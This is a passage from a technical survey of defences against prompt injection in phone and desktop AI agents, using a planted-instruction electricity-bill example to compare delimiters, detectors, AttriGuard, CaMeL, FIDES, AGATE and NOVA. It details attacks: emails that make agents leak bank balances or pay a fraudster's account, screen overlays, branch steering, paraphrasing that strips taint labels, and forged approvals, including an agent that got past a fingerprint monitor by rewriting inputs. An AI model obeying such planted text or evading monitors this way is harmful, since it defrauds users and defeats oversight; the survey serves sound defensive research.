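| Removing faint text | Catches only faint text | Misses it | Proposed |
| Rechecking before the tap | Misses it, because both pictures contain the overlay | Catches it if it changes the picture | Tested on desktop Linux |

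The strongest defence against this attack would combine two of the defences above. The bank would hide overlays while its payment page was open, and the agent's software would confirm just before the tap that the bank's window was still in front. This would cover both timings without relying on the model to detect the attack, but it would depend on the bank's cooperation and need testing on real phones.

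The same combination would not stop the changed account or a leaking message planted in an email's visible text, because both arrive through the real mail app.

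## Detecting planted instructions in genuine content

An instruction planted in a real email would pass every check in the previous section, so detecting it requires analysing what the text means. This is difficult because the model receives the user's request and the email in one sequence, and because legitimate emails contain instructions too. An electricity company may ask a customer to quote a reference number when paying a bill, and if the agent ignored this, the company might not be able to match the payment to the customer's account.

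Developers can change the prompt, scan the content before the agent reads it, or test whether the content has changed what the agent is about to do.

### Changing the prompt

Three inexpensive methods alter only the text that the model receives:

- **Delimiters** are markers around the email, with an explanation that everything between them is data.
- **A warning** in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, says that content from apps and websites is untrusted.
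- **Repeating the task** after the email makes the user's request the last instruction the model reads. This is also known as sandwiching.

These methods add little delay. When Wang and colleagues tested several methods of this kind on GPT-4o-mini, the agent took 94% to 105% of its usual time. But all three methods depend on the model to respect the boundary, because no code enforces it.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares these and other defences with its own, explained below, on 92 user tasks and 882 attack cases from AgentDojo, the benchmark for agents that call tools. In the next table, utility is measured on the 92 tasks without an attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is measured on the 882 attack cases and averaged over four styles of planted text.

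| Defence | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Flash | ASR, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Utility, Llama 3.3 | ASR, Llama 3.3 | Average time, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 16.9% | 60% | 15.5% | 11.5 s |
| Delimiters (Spotlighting) | 57% | 18.3% | 66% | 14.1% | 12.6 s |
| Repeating the task | 62% | 15.2% | 57% | 7.5% | 14.1 s |
| Classifier (PromptGuard) | 40% | 9.6% | 46% | 11.2% | 10.1 s |
| Classifier (PIGuard) | 35% | 0.9% | 37% | 0.6% | 6.7 s |
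| Model that removes instructions (PromptArmor) | 54% | 0.5% | 57% | 1.1% | 21.1 s |
| AttriGuard | 67% | 0.0% | 54% | 0.0% | 32.4 s |

Delimiters made little difference. Repeating the task halved the average attack success rate on Llama but barely changed it on Gemini. These averages combine attack styles with very different success rates. On Gemini, the two styles based on familiar override commands worked in fewer than 2% of cases even with no defence. The two that posed as a message from the user worked in about 33% of cases without delimiters and 35% to 36% with them.

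### Scanning the content first

An injection classifier is a model trained to estimate how likely a text is to contain a planted instruction. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software can remove the text, block it or raise an alarm. PromptArmor instead prompts a general-purpose model, with no special training, to find and delete planted instructions.

PIGuard reduced the attack success rate to below 1%, but the Gemini agent completed only 32 of the 92 ordinary tasks with it, compared with 50 with PromptArmor and 53 with no defence. One likely reason is that the defences remove different amounts of text. If a scanner rejects a whole email because of one sentence, the agent also loses the legitimate content, such as a bill. Wang and colleagues found that only 6 of the 41 defences they surveyed worked at the level of a passage or smaller.

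Newer detectors do better on their own tests. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports that a small detector for web pages scored 93 to 98 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 1.35% to 7.40%, depending on whether it read the page as HTML, simplified text or an accessibility tree.

False alarms on harmless pages add up over a long task, as false alarms before a tap do. If they are independent, an agent that reads 20 harmless pages has a 24% chance of at least one false alarm at the lower rate and a 79% chance at the higher rate.

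### Results on phones

Chen and colleagues tested two defences on MobileWorldSafety's 142 attacked tasks. The first was a prompt warning the model to treat content from the phone's apps and tools as untrusted. The second kept this warning and added a scanner that looked for planted instructions in on-screen text and tool output. It also checked each action beforehand for unauthorised recipients, risky operations and steps beyond the user's task, and withheld any action it flagged.

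| Agent and defence | Failed before meeting the attack | Attacked (executed or partial) | Completed safely | Stalled | ASR, scorable runs | Task completion under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, none | 18 | 64 | 58 | 2 | 51.6% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3.5, warning | 15 | 47 | 60 | 20 | 37.0% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3.5, warning, scanner and action check | 16 | 45 | 57 | 24 | 35.7% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, none | 16 | 73 | 48 | 5 | 57.9% | 38.1% |
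| Gemini 3 Flash, warning | 19 | 51 | 53 | 19 | 41.5% | 43.1% |

The warning probably did reduce the attack success rate. If the runs are independent, the p-values for the reductions are about 0.02 for Qwen3.5 and 0.01 for Gemini 3 Flash.

For Qwen3.5, however, stalled runs accounted for almost all of the improvement. Successful attacks fell by 17 and stalled runs rose by 18, while safe completions rose by only 2. Gemini's results were somewhat better, with 22 fewer successful attacks, 14 more stalled runs and 5 more safe completions. A stalled run is still better than a successful attack, because the user can pay an unpaid bill herself but cannot undo the leak of her bank balance.

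Adding the scanner and action check to the warning brought almost no benefit. Successful attacks fell from 47 to 45, which chance could easily explain, and safe completions fell by 3. Excluding stalled runs, as GhostEI-Bench does, 43.9% of attacks succeeded with the warning alone and 44.1% with all three layers.

The researchers added the scanner and the action check together, so these results do not show how the scanner would perform by itself. They ran the tasks without an attack only on the undefended Qwen3.5 agent, so it is also unknown how much the defences would hinder normal use. Chen and colleagues describe both experiments as preliminary.

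### Text that fits the task

Chen and colleagues examined the runs and found that scanners were good at catching open commands, such as text telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions. Many of the benchmark's attacks instead look like part of the app's normal content and relate to the agent's current task. In the electricity-bill example, a sentence asking for "recent payment details so that we can reconcile your account" could pass for ordinary customer service.

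*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested how detectors respond to this kind of text. When the researchers placed a harmless-sounding planted instruction inside ordinary text, every detector they tested gave it a score near zero. They identified two different causes:

- Meta's Prompt Guard 2 reacted mainly to how harmful the instruction sounded. It missed mildly worded instructions whether they stood alone or appeared inside other text.
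- ProtectAI's detector was misled by the surrounding material. Coherent text around the instruction pushed its score towards zero, while neutral filler raised it.

In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) took phone screenshots from ten popular apps and edited planted text into the places where users write, such as reviews, comments and posts. A separate model rejected any text that read like an explicit command. The researchers then gave five vision models each screenshot with a harmless task and recorded each model's next action.

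The models chose the attacker's action in 23.0% to 30.2% of the 1,111 screenshots. The kind of action mattered much more than the choice of model. Text suggesting that the agent wait succeeded 88% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, while attempts to trigger less common gestures rarely worked. The study has no matching runs on unedited screenshots, so some of these actions may have been ordinary mistakes. It also covers only one step, so it does not show whether the agent would have gone on to do harm.

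Guo and colleagues also tried a filter that asked a vision model whether each screenshot looked like an authentic, unmodified app screen. It blocked 58.7% of the attacks but also flagged 35 of the 96 clean screenshots (36.5%). The filter looked for flaws in fonts, colours and alignment, not for instructions. In a real attack, the app itself would render the malicious review without these flaws, so the filter would probably catch fewer attacks. In a separate comparison, how realistic a screenshot looked did not correlate with whether the attack succeeded.

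Making a scanner stricter can cause it to flag legitimate instructions. *AlignSentinel* (2026) points out that many detectors treat any instruction in outside content as malicious. They might flag a writing tool's advice to simplify a sentence, even though the user wanted that advice. The paper proposes sorting text into three classes: instructions that conflict with the task, instructions that support it, and text with no instructions. This would help with the bill's request to quote a reference number. However, the detector must know the user's task, and an attacker can still write an instruction that appears to support it.

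### Comparing what the agent does with and without the influence

A scanner checks whether a piece of text looks like an attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) argues that a defence should instead check whether the agent's next action follows from the user's task, because an attacker can reword an attack while keeping its malicious goal.

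AttriGuard approaches this by experiment. Suppose an email tells the agent to include the user's bank balance in the message to her flatmate. After reading the email, the agent proposes a call to the bank's balance function. The defence then works as follows:

1. A second model rewrites the untrusted content to make it less commanding while keeping the facts. It turns structured data into plain sentences and direct commands into reports, so that "send the balance" becomes "the text states that the balance should be sent".
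2. The agent runs again with the same request and the same earlier actions, but with the rewritten content. Keeping the earlier actions fixed prevents the two runs from drifting apart for unrelated reasons.
3. If the second run does not call the same function, AttriGuard blocks the original call.
4. If both runs make the same call with the same inputs, the call goes ahead. If only the inputs differ, another model decides whether the original call is consistent with the user's task.
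5. After blocking a call, AttriGuard returns an empty result with a warning, and the agent can continue with the user's task.

The quantity that He and colleagues would ideally measure is the control effect of the content on a call *c*:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the original content, and p₀(c) is the probability if the content supplied facts but could not steer the agent. If the agent would look up the balance 80% of the time after reading the original email, and 2% of the time if the email could not steer it, the effect is ln(0.80/0.02), or about 3.7. For a call that the user's request already justifies, the effect should be near zero. Commercial models do not usually give access to these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks only whether the agent proposes the call again in one rerun.

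None of the four attack styles succeeded against AttriGuard on either model in the table. In a separate test on GPT-4.1-mini, rewriting only the structured data left an attack success rate of 12.2%, and also turning commands into reports reduced it to zero. AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only for the check. When the agent worked from that text directly, its utility fell from 70.6% to 61.8%.

The main drawback is running time, which roughly tripled. The change in overall utility across 92 tasks was small enough to be due to chance, but Llama's utility on travel tasks fell by about 20%. Some of those tasks need up to 18 calls, and every legitimate call has to pass the comparison.

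Attackers who knew how AttriGuard worked and could make 200 attempts per case succeeded in 4 of 61 cases on Gemini and 6 of 61 on Llama. In every success, they persuaded the agent to visit a particular website. AttriGuard allowed these visits because they seemed like a sensible way to find more information for the user's task.

*CausalArmor* (2026) uses a related method to reduce overhead. It measures whether untrusted passages influence a sensitive action more than the user's request does, and cleans the content only when they do. It reports a near-zero ASR on AgentDojo, with utility similar to an undefended agent's.

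Both defences were tested on tool calls, so they suit declared app functions better than taps. For a screen-driven agent, AttriGuard would need a rewritten version of each screenshot and a way to tell whether two taps had the same purpose. The extra run would also delay each tap further.

### "Our account number has changed"

Suppose the electricity company moves to a new bank and emails its customers the new account number. A fraudster copies the email but substitutes his own account number. The two messages differ only in that number, and the user has never seen either one before.

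None of the methods above can tell them apart:

- Delimiters label the account number as data, which is how the agent would use it anyway.
- The warning tells the agent not to trust the email, but the user has asked it to pay the bill in that email.
- Repeating the task reminds the agent to make the payment.
- A scanner finds ordinary business correspondence.
- AttriGuard's rewritten email still contains the new number, so both runs propose the same payment.

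He and colleagues exclude cases where the user lets untrusted content fully determine a critical input, and they acknowledge that their method cannot verify whether such content is authentic.

Wang and colleagues tested a closely related attack on GPT-4o-mini, in which planted text makes the agent fill in a false value. The attack often succeeded against every defence they tried, including delimiters, repetition and MELON. They had found MELON effective against attacks that tried to trigger an unauthorised tool.

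In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested whether two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard could pick out emails that claimed authority by reading only the email itself. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one pair, the first email claims that company policy has already authorised the user's assistant to send acknowledgements, while the second says only that an automatic reply would be fine.

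The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen email with the claim than to one without it. A detector that guesses scores 0.5, and the two versions scored 0.43 and 0.59. Neither kind of email contained the language Prompt Guard was trained to find, so the results show only that such a detector offers little help when the danger is a false claim.

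The researchers also argue informally that better detectors could not fully solve the problem. An attacker can always make a claim that would justify the action if it were true. Without independent evidence, the agent must either accept the claim and sometimes be deceived, or reject it and sometimes refuse a legitimate request. For example, a detector that reads only the text must treat the two account-change emails alike, because nothing in the text shows which account belongs to the company.

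Real frauds often contain mistakes, such as a wrong customer number, so reading the text carefully is still worthwhile. But a careful attacker can avoid mistakes, so determining whether the text is fraudulent requires information from outside it.

| Information from outside the email | What it can show | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The account the user paid last month | The number has changed | Whether the company made the change |
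| The mail provider's check on the sender's domain | Which domain sent the message | Whether the domain is a lookalike or someone has taken over the company's mailbox |
| The bank's record of the account holder's name | Whether the name matches the payee | Whether a fraudster opened an account under a similar name |
| Confirmation from the company, using contact details from an earlier bill | Whether the company recognises the new account | Little, provided the earlier details are genuine |

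The agent must not take the contact details for a check from the suspicious email, because the fraudster could answer the call. It also has to know when to check. A simple rule could require a check whenever a payee's account number changes, so the agent wouldn't have to judge whether the email is genuine. This would delay some genuine payments, but companies rarely change bank accounts, so the inconvenience should be small.

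### Why detectors are still worth using

A stranger can send the same crude instruction to thousands of people at almost no cost, so many attackers will not write a careful imitation of a bill. A scanner can stop many of these crude instructions before the agent reads them.

A separate detector can also catch attacks that the agent's own model would recognise but still follow. *BrowseSafe++* tested 15 models both as detectors and as agents on the same pages. When a model followed the planted instruction, it had flagged the page as an attack in the detection test in 74% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the instruction on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5. Running detection as a separate step lets code act on the result before the agent can follow the instruction.

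An agent that resists attacks may also be poor at reporting them, and if it ignores an attack silently, the user does not learn that someone is targeting her. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave 4,300 emails with planted instructions to Llama 3.3 and to a version of it trained to resist such attacks. They asked both models to summarise the emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent the messages the attackers wanted, but the original flagged 89.8% of the attacks and the trained version flagged 54.6%.

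The software's response to an alarm matters as much as the detector's accuracy. Stopping the whole task leaves it unfinished, even when the alarm is false. The software could instead remove the suspicious passage, as PromptArmor does, or require a stricter check before the next critical action. In the electricity-bill task, it might delete the request for the user's bank balance and let the agent continue with the payee, account number and amount. The software should never relax its checks on the payment because a scan found nothing, since the email with the fraudster's account number would probably pass the scan.

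## Fixing the plan and tracking data across steps

A scanner examines one email or screen at a time, but some attacks become harmful only when the agent combines several steps. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance guide that tells an agent to read a "deployment check" value from a file and copy it into an internet domain's public record. Both steps are routine, but the value is really the server's login credential, and whoever controls the domain can read it.

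The leaking message works the same way. The agent may have good reasons to look up the user's bank balance and to message her flatmate, but the harm comes only from putting the balance in the message.

Two terms help to describe these attacks:

- **Control flow** is which actions run, in what order and under what conditions.
- **Data flow** is which values reach those actions.

The leaking message changes both the agent's steps and the data flow, because the planted text adds a step that looks up the balance and sends the result to the flatmate. The changed account affects only the data flow, since the agent takes exactly the steps the user asked for.

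### How CaMeL would pay the bill

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes the control flow in advance and then tracks the data. It builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, one model plans the task and a separate model reads untrusted material. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and proposes an extension.

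For the electricity bill, the planning model might write this program:

```
email = find_email("latest electricity bill")
bill = ask_reader("Extract the payee, account and amount", email)
pay(bill.payee, bill.account, bill.amount)
send_message("flatmate", bill.amount / 2)
```

CaMeL would then carry out the task as follows:

1. The planner writes the whole program from the user's request and the list of available tools. It never sees the email.
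2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. Only the interpreter can call tools.
3. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter passes the text to the reading model. This model has no tools and can only return an answer in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter stores each value with a record of where it came from and who may read it. Half the amount inherits the record of the amount.
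5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a rule that examines the call, its inputs and their records. The rule allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

Planted text in the email cannot add a fifth line to the program, because the planner has already finished writing it. The reading model may still follow the text, but the worst it can do is return a false value. ACE's abstract plan restricts the control flow in much the same way.

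The rules deal with false values. Nikolaou and colleagues give one for payments, written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about every point in a program's run:

**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

In words, whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may be tainted. The program above breaks this rule even when the bill is genuine, because both values come from an email. The rule would protect the user from the changed account, but it would also stop her from paying any bill this way. A practical version needs an exception for values she has approved.

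### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks a call against its rules only when the program reaches that call, so a long task may fail near the end. For example, CaMeL could let the agent pay the bill and then block its message to the flatmate.

CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before any tool runs. It maps every path that a run of the program could take, and a model checker tests the rules on each path. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the planner tries to repair the program. In the electricity bill task, the planner could add a request for approval before the payment.

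This method can also enforce rules about the whole run, such as "every payment must eventually lead to a message to the flatmate". CaMeL's checks on individual calls cannot easily express such a rule.

The map is an approximation, especially for loops, so the checker may reject some safe programs. It also contains no actual values, so it can show that the account number will come from an email, but not whether the number matches the one the user paid last month. CaMeL therefore still has to run its own checks as the program executes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans inherit Python features, such as exceptions that change the order of steps, which make it harder to predict where data will go.

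Someone also has to write the rules. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that there is no automatic way to derive them, that most users cannot judge which permissions are risky, and that people differ in what they want to share.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

Information-flow control is a general method for such rules. Software attaches labels to data, passes them on to anything computed from that data, and uses them to decide where the data may go. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers apply it to agents in a system called FIDES. It uses two kinds of label:

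- **Trust** is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U).
- **Secrecy** can be a list of the people allowed to read the data.

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. If the trust labels are *t*₁ and *t*₂ and the lists of readers are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the combined label is:

(*t*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*t*₂, *R*₂) = (*t*₁ ⊔ *t*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

The trust part is U if either input is U. The list of readers contains only people who appear on both lists.

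The labels for the electricity bill might look like this:

| Data | Source | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatmate as the recipient | User's request | Trusted | User, flatmate |
| Payee and account number | Email | Untrusted | User, bank |
| Amount | Email | Untrusted | User, bank, flatmate |
| Half the amount | Computed from the email | Untrusted | User, bank, flatmate |
| Bank balance | Bank app | Trusted | User, bank |

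The flatmate is allowed to read the amount she owes because the user asked the agent to tell her, but no one asked the agent to share the balance.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. An action with serious consequences may go ahead only if the decision to take it and all its inputs are trusted, and information may go only to people who are allowed to read it. Designers can relax the first rule for particular inputs. For example, a message may contain untrusted text as long as the choice of recipient is trusted. Applied to the bill, with an exception for approved payments, the rules become:

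```
allow pay(payee, account, amount)
    if all three values are trusted
    or the user has approved these exact values

allow send_message(recipient, text)
    if the recipient is trusted
    and every recipient is a permitted reader of the text
```

Under these rules, the three attacks would have different results:

- **The changed account.** The account number is untrusted because it came from an email, so it can't reach the payment without the user's approval.
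- **The leaking message.** A message that combines the amount with the balance has only the user and the bank as permitted readers. The flatmate is not on the list, so the software blocks the message.
- **The bank overlay.** The labels help only if the software knows where the text came from. If it labels everything on the payment screen as coming from the bank, it will trust the false payee.

A genuine bill also has an untrusted account number, so the user would have to approve every payment. FIDES can reduce these approval requests by accounting for how much information a value can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice from a short list carries a few, so a designer may accept such values even from an untrusted source.

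For the bill, the reading model could choose from the user's saved payees, as in the restricted payment function suggested earlier for banks. With ten saved payees, the email could influence about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) through this choice, and at worst the agent would pay the wrong saved payee. The amount would need a separate safeguard, such as a limit based on earlier bills.

Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. FIDES therefore doesn't protect against a malicious tool that influences the planner through its description, an attack that ACE was designed to resist.

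### How paraphrasing removes a label

Labels are useful only if they stay attached when a model rewrites the data. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, July 2026), a study of add-on skills for agents, describes a monitor that tagged sensitive text and checked every tool call for it. The study's attacks included calling unauthorised tools, passing secrets to untrusted recipients and combining harmless skills into a harmful sequence.

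The monitor cut the share of attacks that reached their target from 100% to 23%. It tracked sensitive data correctly in only 66.67% of cases, and Badhe and Tiwari explain that it lost the tags when an attacker told the model to paraphrase or summarise a secret. For example, a monitor that searches for "£2,140" will miss "just over two thousand pounds".

FIDES avoids this problem because it doesn't look for the secret in the model's output. It assumes that anything the model has read may have influenced anything it writes. If the model has read messages *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, its whole output receives the combined label:

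label(output) = label(*m*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(*m*ₙ)

Once the balance is among those messages, everything the model writes is closed to the flatmate, however the model words it.

However, this also blocks a lot of legitimate work. After an ordinary agent has read one email, all its later decisions count as untrusted. It can no longer pay the bill without approval or take any other serious action in the same conversation, even one unrelated to the email. Ahn and Lee's modified Android blocked legitimate messages for much the same reason.

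### Hiding data from the planner

FIDES recovers some of this lost work by keeping untrusted data away from the planner. When a tool returns data that would make the planner's label stricter, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still use that name to pass the data to a later call without reading it. If the planner needs information from the contents, it can query a separate reading model, and the answer goes into another variable with its own label.

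*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats CaMeL and FIDES as two implementations of the dual-LLM pattern, since both keep untrusted data out of the planner's context. They differ mainly in when they plan. CaMeL writes the whole program at the start, whereas FIDES chooses one action at a time and lets the planner read any results that would not change its label.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo and compared it with a basic agent that tracks labels but does not hide any data:

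- With the rules switched on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1.
- With the rules switched off, hiding the data reduced utility by 6.3%, because the planner had less information and a more complicated job.
- With appropriate rules, FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark. Without them, attacks succeeded against every design in the study, including FIDES.

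The last result means that the rules have to check the values the email supplies, even when the email is hidden from the planner. FIDES's perfect score also depends on the researchers' choice of suitable rules for AgentDojo's simulated services, and a phone would need such rules for the user's real apps.

Some information can still leak through the agent's choice of actions. Suppose the agent pays the bill and messages the flatmate only if the user has enough money in her account. Even if the message doesn't mention the balance, the flatmate can infer something about it from receiving the message. Costa and colleagues leave this kind of leak outside their guarantee because preventing it would mean forbidding almost every outgoing action after the agent had read anything secret.

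In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that it had added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Developers can now have the framework pass labels from one tool call to the next and check them before a sensitive tool runs.

### Tracking data between tools and sessions

An agent may save a note during one task and read it weeks later. Suppose the agent follows the stranger's email and records a new account number for the electricity company. If the memory stores only the text, the agent can't tell next month that the number came from a stranger, and may treat it as something the user told it. The memory therefore has to store the taint along with the note.

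AGATE keeps its records outside the conversation so they can outlast a single task. It works with three existing agent platforms, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode and OpenClaw, none of which is designed for phones. Before an action runs, ordinary code checks who authorised it and where its data came from.

To track data, AGATE divides the text an agent reads into 12-character pieces and stores a fingerprint of each piece with its source and session. When a later action would send data across a protected boundary, AGATE compares the outgoing text with these fingerprints. It also tracks files, so it can connect a command to a file the agent wrote earlier.

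The agent's authority to act must come from the operator's settings or from an approval recorded by the platform. Writing "the user has approved this" in a file does not change that record. By default, an approval covers one exact set of inputs, lasts 30 minutes and allows three uses. If the account number changed after the user approved a payment, the agent would have to ask again.

As an extra safeguard, when the agent tries to write to a protected memory file, AGATE saves the text as a draft until the operator approves it. This covers the usual tools for writing and editing files, but an agent might make the same change with a system command. AGATE also deletes old fingerprints when it reaches their storage limit, so it could lose the record of a note's source before the agent reads the note again.

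Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested forged approvals in memory files, using simulated business tools. In one scenario, a file contained a false claim that the user had permanently approved refunds. AGATE denied the refund when the operator's approved list contained no tools. In another, the agent was supposed to delete emails permanently only if the user had authorised it. AGATE detected text from an untrusted source and blocked the first attempt, but the agent then rewrote the inputs, which defeated the fingerprints, and a later deletion request went through. Paraphrasing similarly defeated the tags in Badhe and Tiwari's experiment.

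The study ran 12 business scenarios on two platforms. On OpenCode, where AGATE only recorded events, the agent made the call the researchers were looking for in all 12. On DeepSeek Harness, where AGATE could block events, the agent made it in 2. One of those two calls was a legitimate message to the right person, and the platforms differ in other ways, so the study does not establish how much AGATE reduces the success of attacks.

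Fingerprints also cause false alarms because ordinary work involves copying text. AGATE denied at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight denials, five involved legitimate reuse of text, two came from confusion over file names, and one correctly applied the operator's rule. The researchers did not measure how many tasks failed as a result.

Fingerprints miss rewritten text. Whole-output labels still cover it, but they restrict almost everything the model does after reading something untrusted, so fingerprints allow more ordinary work. For payments and bank data, whole-output labels are safer, provided that the planner can keep working without reading the data.

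### Planning for a screen the planner cannot see

A program made of function calls can be short because each function returns a known type of result. Screens are less predictable. A bank app, for example, may open on its home page, ask the user to log in or show a notice about new terms. The planner can handle this by looking at the screen before every action, but that exposes it to whatever an attacker has put there.

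Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to computer-use agents, which operate desktop software through its screen. Their planner never sees the screen. It writes one large program in advance, with a branch for each situation it expects, and a separate vision model answers questions about the screen while the program runs. They call the method NOVA. Each part of the program has three stages:

1. **Observe.** The vision model describes the screen or lists what is on it.
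2. **Verify.** A model compares the description with a condition in the plan, such as "the login page is open". The answer determines which branch the program follows.
3. **Act.** The vision model finds the coordinates of a button or field, and the program clicks or types there.

Part of the program for the bill might look like this:

```
screen = describe_screen()
if verify(screen, "the payment page is open"):
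    tap(find("account number field"))
    type(bill.account)
elif verify(screen, "the bank is asking the user to log in"):
    hand_over_to_user()
else:
    return_to_bank_home_page()
```

Text on the screen can influence the answers but can't add another branch. If an advertisement contained an instruction to email the user's passwords, the program would have no line to carry it out.

The programs become much longer as a result. The table compares average plans for AgentDojo's function calls with plans for desktop tasks.

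| Plan | Lines of code | Tool calls | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on AgentDojo | 51.8 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| CaMeL on desktop tasks, without NOVA | 71.6 | 19.8 | 11.3 |
| CaMeL on desktop tasks, with NOVA | 213.3 | 41.1 | 39.7 |

About half of a desktop plan is fallbacks that a given run does not use, but they are worth having. Within three attempts, the agent completed 11 of 60 tasks without NOVA and 35 of the same 60 with it.

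### How much work the isolated agents completed

Foerster and colleagues tested their planner on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks in programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and an email client. They combined the planner with three agents, which supplied the vision. Each agent's task set appears to contain the tasks it had completed without isolation, since the size of the set matches the undefended agent's published success rate.

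| Agent used for vision | Tasks in its set | Completed in one attempt | Within three attempts | Within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 35 (58.3%) | 39 (65.0%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (28.9%) | 37 (48.7%) | 48 (63.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 57 (52.3%) | 62 (56.9%) |

The paper's headline claim is that the method retains up to 57% of frontier models' performance. This figure is for Claude after five attempts, and it assumes that something can identify the successful attempt. A benchmark can reset the computer between attempts, but a phone agent that tried five times to pay a bill might pay it more than once. The single-attempt result, 28.4%, is a better guide to performance on tasks with irreversible actions.

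The other headline claim, that performance improves by up to 19% for smaller models, also depends on repeated attempts. On all 339 tasks that the benchmark can score automatically, UI-TARS with isolation completed 51 (15.0%) in one attempt and 77 (22.7%) within three. The published figures imply that the undefended agent completed 60 (17.7%), so with a single attempt, isolation slightly reduced the number of tasks this weaker model completed.

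Tasks that involved several applications had the lowest success rate of any category, with 11 of 100 completed within three attempts. Isolation may not be the reason, since the undefended agent seems to have completed only five. Still, the result is little reason for confidence about a job that spans mail, bank and chat apps.

The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of vision model. On a subset of 17 tasks, GPT-5 planned 12 successfully, the most of the nine planners tested. Weaker planners left out fallbacks or lacked knowledge of how to navigate complicated software. The method relies heavily on predicting what will appear, so more recent models may do better.

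Writing the whole plan at the start also uses fewer tokens, the units of text that models process. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planner again with the full history at every step. Its success rates on the UI-TARS tasks were similar, at 33.3% in one attempt and 66.7% within five.

### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

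For some requests, the right actions depend on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues give the example of asking an agent to complete today's tasks from a to-do list. The planner can't write a program for this without reading the list, but if it does, an attacker who has added an item can influence the plan. No arrangement of the two models removes this difficulty, because the user has asked the agent to follow instructions from the list.

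The to-do list is a context-dependent task, a kind that Wang and colleagues found many benchmarks overlook. Their benchmark, AgentPI, covers five types of these tasks. In their tests of eight defences, those that strictly limited the agent's actions often took up to three times as long or refused complex tasks early on.

Foerster and colleagues are more optimistic. Their results suggest that many tasks that seem to depend on the screen can be planned in advance if the plan has enough branches. The electricity bill is probably one of them, because the user's request already determines the main steps, even though almost every value comes from the email. If the user had instead asked the agent to "do whatever the landlord's email asks", the email would determine the steps too.

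### Steering the agent into the wrong branch

A fixed program still has to decide which branch to follow, and an attacker can influence that decision by changing what the vision model sees. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They demonstrated it with two kinds of hostile web advertisement:

- One advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a routine for closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to a website chosen by the attacker.
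- The other contained small changes to its pixels, which made the vision model return the wrong coordinates while giving a plausible explanation.

The researchers tried two defences, and neither was reliable. The first compared the vision model's answer with the underlying structure of the web page. It stopped the fake cookie notice in simple banner advertisements but missed it in interactive ones. The second used an independent model to check the answer. It struggled to tell fake cookie notices from real ones without disrupting ordinary tasks, and the pixel attack got past it even when it was strict enough to cause many false alarms.

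CaMeL's rules need named inputs, but a click supplies only coordinates, so the rules would not have helped much and Foerster and colleagues left them out. As a result, the plan-first design still protects the control flow when an agent works through a screen, but it loses most of CaMeL's protection for the data flow.

The bank overlay is a form of branch steering. If a hostile app covers the payment page with a convincing imitation, the vision model may identify it as the right page with the correct payee. The program then takes the branch that makes the payment. Foerster and colleagues expect this attack to be harder than the fake cookie notice, because it may have to mislead the vision model several times in a way that fits the plan. They did not test a payment, and they ran their attacks only in web browsers on a desktop computer.

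A phone agent could reduce this risk by using the screen only for low-risk steps, such as opening the right email, and making the payment through a declared function if the bank offers one. A check could then use the label on the account number.

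## Checking each action before it runs

An action check examines what an agent is about to do and decides whether the phone should carry it out. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes the basic arrangement, in which the model proposes an action and the program that hosts the agent authorises it. The check can stop a payment to the wrong account without having to recognise an attack, whether the cause was a fraudulent email, a hostile overlay or the model's own mistake.

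There are three main ways to make the decision:

- **Fixed rules.** A person writes the rules in advance, and code applies them to every task.
- **Generated rules.** A model writes rules for one task from the user's request, and code applies them.
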